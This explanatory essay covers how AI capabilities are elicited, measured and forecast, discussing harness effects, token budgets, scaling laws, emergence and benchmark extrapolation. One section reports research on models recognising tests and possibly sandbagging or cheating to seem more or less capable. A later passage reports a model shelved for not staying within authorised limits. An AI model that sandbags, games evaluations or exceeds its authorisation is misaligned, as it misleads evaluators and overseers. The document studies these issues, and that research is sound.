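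Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. But each gain applies to a particular benchmark, so a gain of 9 on school mathematics does not make a model as good overall as one trained with nine times the compute. Davidson and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting produced smaller gains in more recent models. Today's reasoning models write out a chain of thought by default, so users no longer need to know to ask for one.

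METR (2024) tried to measure how much more capability outsiders can get from a model after its developer has post-trained it. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server. The raw pre-trained model succeeded 5 percent of the time, though this figure is probably too low because METR spent only a day or two getting that model to work. The version OpenAI had released by June 2023 succeeded 30 percent of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get from a model whose developer has trained it competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

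### GPT-6 Astra under different conditions

Developers can also underestimate their own models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 percent on it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness deleted its private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises earlier material when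 the record gets too long. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also found a large difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

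| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is about as large when the effort is the same. To achieve the better results, which also cost less, Astra needed to retain what it had already worked out.

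Both scores are valid, but they have different uses. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different developers, while the Provider Adapter result better shows what Astra can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

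Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built from 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose problems he considered significant and difficult from the many hundreds that Erdős posed. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

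Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five problems. Each solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 limit would have cut them all off. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test. Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 3 percent, because the extra attempts did not follow a fixed procedure.

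### What success and failure show

A model that succeeds at a task has the ability under the conditions of that test, but a failure shows only that those conditions were not enough. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and better elicitation may raise the score. In the Erdős test, for instance, a model might find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code.

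A success can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have been lucky, seen the answer in training, cheated or had help that real users could not give. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any was correct. In some runs, they also told the models whether each answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A doctor using a model would have nobody to say which of its suggestions was correct.

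Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure that a model can't solve a problem. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, which matches Astra's success rate on two of the Erdős problems. One attempt would fail 67 percent of the time, three attempts would all fail 30 percent of the time, and ten would all fail less than 2 percent of the time. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at the problems Astra never solved, fewer than three per problem on average. These attempts show that Astra could not reliably solve most of those problems with that setup, but they are too few to rule out occasional success on any particular one.

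Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once that month. So at least 12 problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests were solved within about two months. This does not show that Astra could have solved them with a larger budget, because OpenAI's release came from a different model. But a forecast, based on the September score, that AI would be unable to solve these problems for years would have been wrong.

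### What narrows the gap

The simplest way to find a model's hidden abilities is to let it use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
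| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks show little gain mainly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example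 by running a program.

In AISI's tests of computer hacking, tasks that take skilled people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks that take people about two hours with 80 percent reliability. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. No model completed a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Large budgets can also waste money on unproductive tokens, as AISI notes, so testers have to decide when to stop.

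It is less clear how much a better harness helps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on the same 139 questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses, and that of GPT-5.5 by 6. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace had predicted that harnesses would matter less for more capable models, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap on the harder questions when the faulty runs were excluded. The simplest harness had slightly different tools from the others, which may explain some of the difference.

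METR (2026) found no such benefit from Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming. It compared them with its own general-purpose harnesses by repeatedly resampling the results. Claude Code did better in 50.7 percent of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did better in only 14.5 percent with GPT-5. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests run without human input.

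These results are compatible if a bad harness can greatly reduce a model's performance but a competent one is hard to improve on. The harness that held back GPT-5.6 Sol kept deleting what the model had worked out. In METR's 2024 tests, two open-source harnesses also did noticeably worse than METR's most basic harness with the same model.

How hard a tester should try depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is misuse, the tester should put in about as much effort as the people who might misuse the model. For example, a developer's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and teams of agents, with resources matched to what such people could obtain.

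Independent evaluators help because they try different methods and have less at stake in the result. They also retest models that developers have changed. AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in 3 of 10 attempts completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. But outsiders often have less access than the developer. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through a limited service that OpenAI offered to customers, and thought full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

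### What widens the gap

A testing procedure that was adequate for older models may understate the abilities of newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. Small budgets hid some of this improvement. In AISI's hacking tests, the estimated trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Testers who keep the budget fixed may therefore underestimate the rate of progress as well as the current level of ability.

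Larger budgets and better harnesses also won't reveal much if a model recognises the test and holds back. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records of AI conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given a random record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

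Every model tended to judge records produced by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, and which model produced a record explained about 11 percent of the variation in the answers. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this. They also asked the models directly, so their results do not measure how often models think about being tested when nobody raises the subject. Developers and evaluators have seen models do this unprompted. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training.

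A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat and appear more capable than it is. A model may also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and much of the evidence that Li and colleagues review concerns how well models behave in tests, not how capable they appear. But sandbagging would be hard to detect by increasing the budget, because the score would level off as it does when a model reaches a genuine limit.

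### What developers know before the public

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model named Astra had made ten advances in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine reported. Epoch AI had early access for its Erdős test, but the public could not use the model until September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. Anyone who dates an ability by the release of the first model to have it will date it too late, in this case by at least a month. Mathematicians could check Astra's proofs themselves, but with most other abilities, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's description.

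The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who said that two models that were already public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, had proved one of the ten results through their ordinary chat windows since the announcement. Knowing that a problem can be solved makes it easier to solve, and a model with web access might have found the published proof. Still, if the report is right, the public may have had access to this ability for some time without anyone asking the question that would have revealed it.

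Developers do not always release what they build. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The public learned why OpenAI withheld the model, but little about what else it could do. The 700 or so proofs of October also came from an unreleased OpenAI model, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

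When a developer announces such results, outsiders rarely learn how many problems it tried or how much it spent. Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest a much more reliable model than ten in 1,000. Epoch AI built its Erdős benchmark partly because the most impressive mathematical results had come from inside AI companies that disclosed little about how they got them.

Much academic research describes models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models using Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At the time of testing, the median paper's models were about 10 points behind the best publicly available model, more than the 8 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did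 not give a date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was only 3.5 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a better model. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21 percent of the papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, so readers of the others often can't tell whether a model failed a task with reasoning on or off.

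## Forecasting from training compute

Some forecasters start from scaling laws, which let a developer calculate a model's average error before training it. Their chain of inference has five steps:

1. Project how much developers will spend on training and how much computation a dollar will buy.
2. Work out the resulting training compute.
3. Adjust it for better algorithms.
4. Use a scaling law to calculate the model's average error in predicting text.
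5. Infer from that error which tasks the model will be able to do.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that trends in compute, investment and scaling laws do help predict AI capability. They also want independent researchers to test the influential forecasting models that rely on compute, as happens with climate models. The last step in these forecasts, from an AI model's error to the tasks it can do, needs the most testing.

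### From spending to average error

Training compute is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of training in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, which is a fourfold increase each year. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth, and larger budgets explain more. Baily and colleagues' comparison of graphics chips from 2007 and 2024 implies that computation per dollar grew about 27 percent a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had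 grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million to $8 billion in five years and $630 billion in ten. Companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so a forecaster can reasonably extend the trend for a few years, but a forecaster who extends it for ten also needs to explain who will pay for such expensive runs.

The scaling laws for the next step go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the average error, or loss, fell along smooth curves as they increased parameters, data or compute. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as data and compute were plentiful. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, so that a developer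 with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Their formula for the loss is

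loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where

- N is the number of parameters;
- D is the number of tokens in the training data;
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly which word comes next;
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters;
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of data.

The researchers fitted the constants to their training runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to adjust the weights.

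DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss, the 0.25, comes from the shortage of data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 before the terms are rounded.

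A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 14 percent, as a geometric mean over many tokens. Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher, scoring 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

### Corrections to the scaling laws

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier advice mainly on how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled their training runs. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the simpler explanation that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a small model, and most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were small. Pearce and Song reproduced both results with their own tiny models by counting the parameters each way.

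The 2022 paper also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants matched the data poorly. They implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The mistake came from rounding and from a fitting program that stopped too early. The early stop also explained why the reported margins of error were so small. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

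The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, and they imply about 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares the two versions, including their forecasts for a model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | 100 times Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
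| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Loss, constants of 2022 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Loss, constants of 2024 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Gopher, but their predictions for the largest model differ by about 0.07, which is more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in either version. With the corrected constants, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.81, because E alone is 1.82.

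A close fit to past training runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss on one collection of runs, but that its error on the most distant extrapolations was about three times its error within the range of the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla approach as still widely used.

Forecasters also need to know how a developer divided its compute between parameters and data. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train small models on far more data than the rule recommends because small models are cheap to run. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 20 percent more compute than training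 Chinchilla did, yet the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.02, higher than Chinchilla's 1.97. In return, the model costs roughly a ninth as much to run.

### Emergent abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and even a clear improvement in it doesn't raise every test score. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but in college mathematics it scored 32 percent to Gopher's 37.

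Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP, over four times as much, so the threshold depends on more than compute.

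A model's failure at a task can also mislead people about what larger models will be able to do. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that a different design might be necessary. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing, using about eight times as much compute and no major change of design.

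Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

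| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter between the first row and the last, while success on the whole task rises eightfold. If larger models gradually become more accurate at each step, whole-task success can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with addition problems. Quanta Magazine reports that when they gave credit for digits that were nearly or partly right, the models improved gradually with size.

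Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise steady progress, and had found that on six tasks the models' loss improved even while their scores were still close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

Later evidence supports their caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can improve by tiny amounts, instead of counting right answers. That probability still began to rise only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some real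 discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

The reply settles that a sudden jump in a score isn't enough to show a sudden change inside the model, but the jump can still matter in practice. Invoice software that gets nine steps out of ten right is of little use to a company if the tenth step pays the wrong supplier. The software becomes useful to that company within a narrow range of accuracy per step, even if the underlying skill improves smoothly.

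The reply is most helpful to forecasters when they can measure the smooth quantity in small models and know how it relates to success on the whole task. Even then, small errors in the forecast grow over many steps. A forecast of 0.95 per step implies 60 percent success on a ten-step task, but if the true figure is 0.93 or 0.97, success will be 48 or 74 percent. Real tasks are even harder to forecast, because a model may notice and repair its own mistakes, or one mistake may cause several more.

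### Predictions made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the best-known predictions from compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

OpenAI also tried to predict how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, left out the 15 hardest, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then extrapolated each group's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction it published for one group closely matched GPT-4's result, and OpenAI says its predictions for four of the other five were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

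These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI knew how it had trained the smaller models, it used the same methods for GPT-4, and smaller models could already solve some of the problems. The report also gives an example in which extrapolation would have failed. On a test of whether a model judges a decision by what was known beforehand instead of by its result, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

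Meta made a similar prediction for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. It first predicted the model's error on the correct answers to a set of science questions, then predicted its score from the relationship between error and accuracy in other models. The forecast extrapolated across about four orders of magnitude in compute, and the final model scored slightly higher than predicted.

Outsiders can't train a series of smaller models for each forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use models that other people had already trained:

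1. They collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks.
2. They reduced each model's scores to a few numbers that captured most of the differences between models.
3. Within each family of models, they related these numbers to training compute. Some families got more capability from the same compute than others.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from these numbers to performance on a harder task.

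This method could predict the results of stronger models, including GPT-4's performance as an agent, from those of weaker ones. Several abilities that had looked emergent followed a smooth curve. But forecasting from compute still requires knowing how efficiently a new model family will use it.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods, some similar to Ruan and colleagues', on 38 models. To forecast frontier models, Pimpale and colleagues chose a method that starts from the release date instead of training compute.

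Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance on a task improved predictably as pre-training loss fell in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could completely change the trend.

On a multiple-choice question, a larger model can have a lower error on the right answer than a smaller model and still choose wrongly. Suppose the smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong answers 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it chooses correctly. If the larger model gives the right answer 0.40 but one of the wrong answers 0.45, it chooses wrongly. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this problem in 2024. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will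 change.

Predictions from training compute have a good record for loss and a mixed one for performance on tasks. The clearest successes came when developers predicted how a model much like their earlier ones would perform on tasks where smaller models had begun to succeed.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The 2022 formula describes only pre-training. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for solving problems. This training can make the model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so it is harder to predict what the model can do from its pre-training loss.

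When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with two new inputs, the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer. Its graphs did not show the amounts of compute, so nobody outside the company could use them to make a numerical forecast.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for the first of these inputs, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

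success = R + (M − R) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

Here R is the success rate before reinforcement learning, M is the highest success rate the training method can reach, C is the compute used so far, H is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. With invented values of R = 20 percent, M = 60 percent and k = 1, success reaches 40 percent when C equals H. Ten times that compute raises it to 56 percent, and further compute brings it closer to 60 percent but never above it.

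The researchers could predict the later part of a training run from the earlier part. In their largest test, they used the first 50,000 hours of a run to predict its result at 100,000 hours, an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with a thousand or more for GPT-4. M also differed between training methods, so a curve fitted to one method may predict another's results poorly. The researchers measured success on problems like those used in training, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to other work.

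Computation at answer time is harder still to include, because the user can change it after training. McFadyen and colleagues found that its benefit also differs between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with its reasoning effort and harness, although its training compute was the same.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have got more from extra post-training than it would have from another very large pre-training run. A forecaster who looked only at total training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

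### How fast do algorithms improve?

Forecasters usually account for better algorithms by converting them into extra compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, they count it as doubling the compute. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this factor.

Estimates of the adjustment range from about 3 to 60 times a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text had halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. The high estimate comes from a 2025 essay by the researcher Aaron Scher, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher looked at how much less compute later models needed to match benchmark scores that earlier models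 had reached.

A forecast depends heavily on which estimate it uses. If actual training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year with the low estimate and 240-fold with the high one. After two years, effective compute would be 144 or 57,600 times today's level.

But the two figures measure different things. Scher's covers everything that helps a later model reach an old score, including better data and answers copied from stronger models. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it can't expect all of that gain when it tries to reach a new level. The low figure is based mostly on the period before reasoning models and leaves out post-training improvements that don't reduce the error in predicting text. I would be wary of a forecast that multiplies frontier compute by either figure without explaining why that figure applies.

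A single yearly figure may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran small experiments on the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and could explain less than a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, out of an estimated total of about 22,000-fold. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, which saves more compute the larger the model is. If most progress depends on scale in this way, developers with little compute gain much less from new algorithms than the leaders do.

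The wide range in effective compute makes little difference to the predicted loss. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.88 with 144 times Chinchilla's compute and 1.84 with 57,600 times. That gap of 0.04 could still matter, because the same formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla only 0.03 apart, and they differed by more than seven points on MMLU. Near the floor, a forecaster has to infer large differences in ability from very small differences in loss.

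### Missing compute figures

To check whether compute predicts ability, researchers need both figures for the same models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined how often both are public for 62 AI systems he selected, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, all released up to August 2026. His measure of ability was METR's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

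Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Among the closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 of those lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

A line through seven points is weak evidence. These points also come from a limited period, during which developers changed their algorithms, data and use of computation at answer time as well as their training compute. The line can't show how much each change contributed. Researchers also can't safely assume that figures are missing at random, because whether the public learns a model's compute depends on who made it, when, and whether its weights are open.

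Costa's percentages do not describe the whole industry, because he chose which systems to analyze and did not include every release. He also found that changes to benchmarks make older and newer scores hard to compare. He used only public evidence, and developers know much more about their own models. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because it had a series of smaller models and knew exactly how much compute each had taken. An outsider trying to make the same prediction for a closed 2026 model would usually have to guess its training compute.

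## Forecasting from benchmark scores

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, but they advertise its benchmark scores. A forecaster can therefore leave compute out and extrapolate from past scores. This method requires only scores and release dates, but it assumes that whatever has been raising scores will continue to do so.

### From percentages to odds

Suppose the best model scores 20 percent on a benchmark this year and 50 percent next year. A straight line through these points reaches 80 percent a year later and 110 percent the year after that, which is impossible. Scores also tend to rise slowly at first, while models fail nearly every question, and again at the end, when only the hardest questions are left.

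A logistic curve has this S shape. To fit one, a forecaster converts each score p into odds, p/(1 − p), and assumes that the odds grow by the same factor every year. A score of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, or one right answer for every four wrong ones. If the score rises to 50 percent, the odds rise fourfold, to 1.

| Year | Odds | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
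| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 16 | 94% | 110% |
| 4 | 64 | 98% | 140% |

With more than two scores, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × t

where t is the time in years and b is the pace of progress. In the example, b is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

Many tests need an adjustment for guessing first. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25 percent right, so the curve should start there instead of at zero. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by the remaining range. A score of 40 percent becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20 percent.

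The first few scores on a hard benchmark are a weak basis for forecasting later ones, because one lucky or unlucky answer can move the forecast by a year or two. If the best model solves one of a test's 50 problems this year and three next year, a logistic curve fitted to those two scores reaches 50 percent about 2.4 years after the second. If the second model had solved four problems, the wait would be 1.7 years, and if it had solved two, 4.5 years.

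A longer history of scores does not always show which curve to use. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to the record scores on five benchmarks, with 7 to 10 points for each. A logistic curve fitted best on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with ceilings of 94 and 92 percent. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics tests. A Gompertz curve, an S-curve that levels off more gradually than it first rises, fitted best on the programming test HumanEval, but its estimated ceiling was 104 percent, which is impossible. On MMLU, all three curves fitted almost equally well, though they give different forecasts.

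### Joining benchmarks into a capability index

Even a good curve is useful only until models reach the top of the benchmark. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where

- C is the model's capability;
- D is the benchmark's difficulty;
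- s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a steepness of 2, the formula predicts scores of 54 percent for GPT-4.5 and 79 percent for GPT-5.

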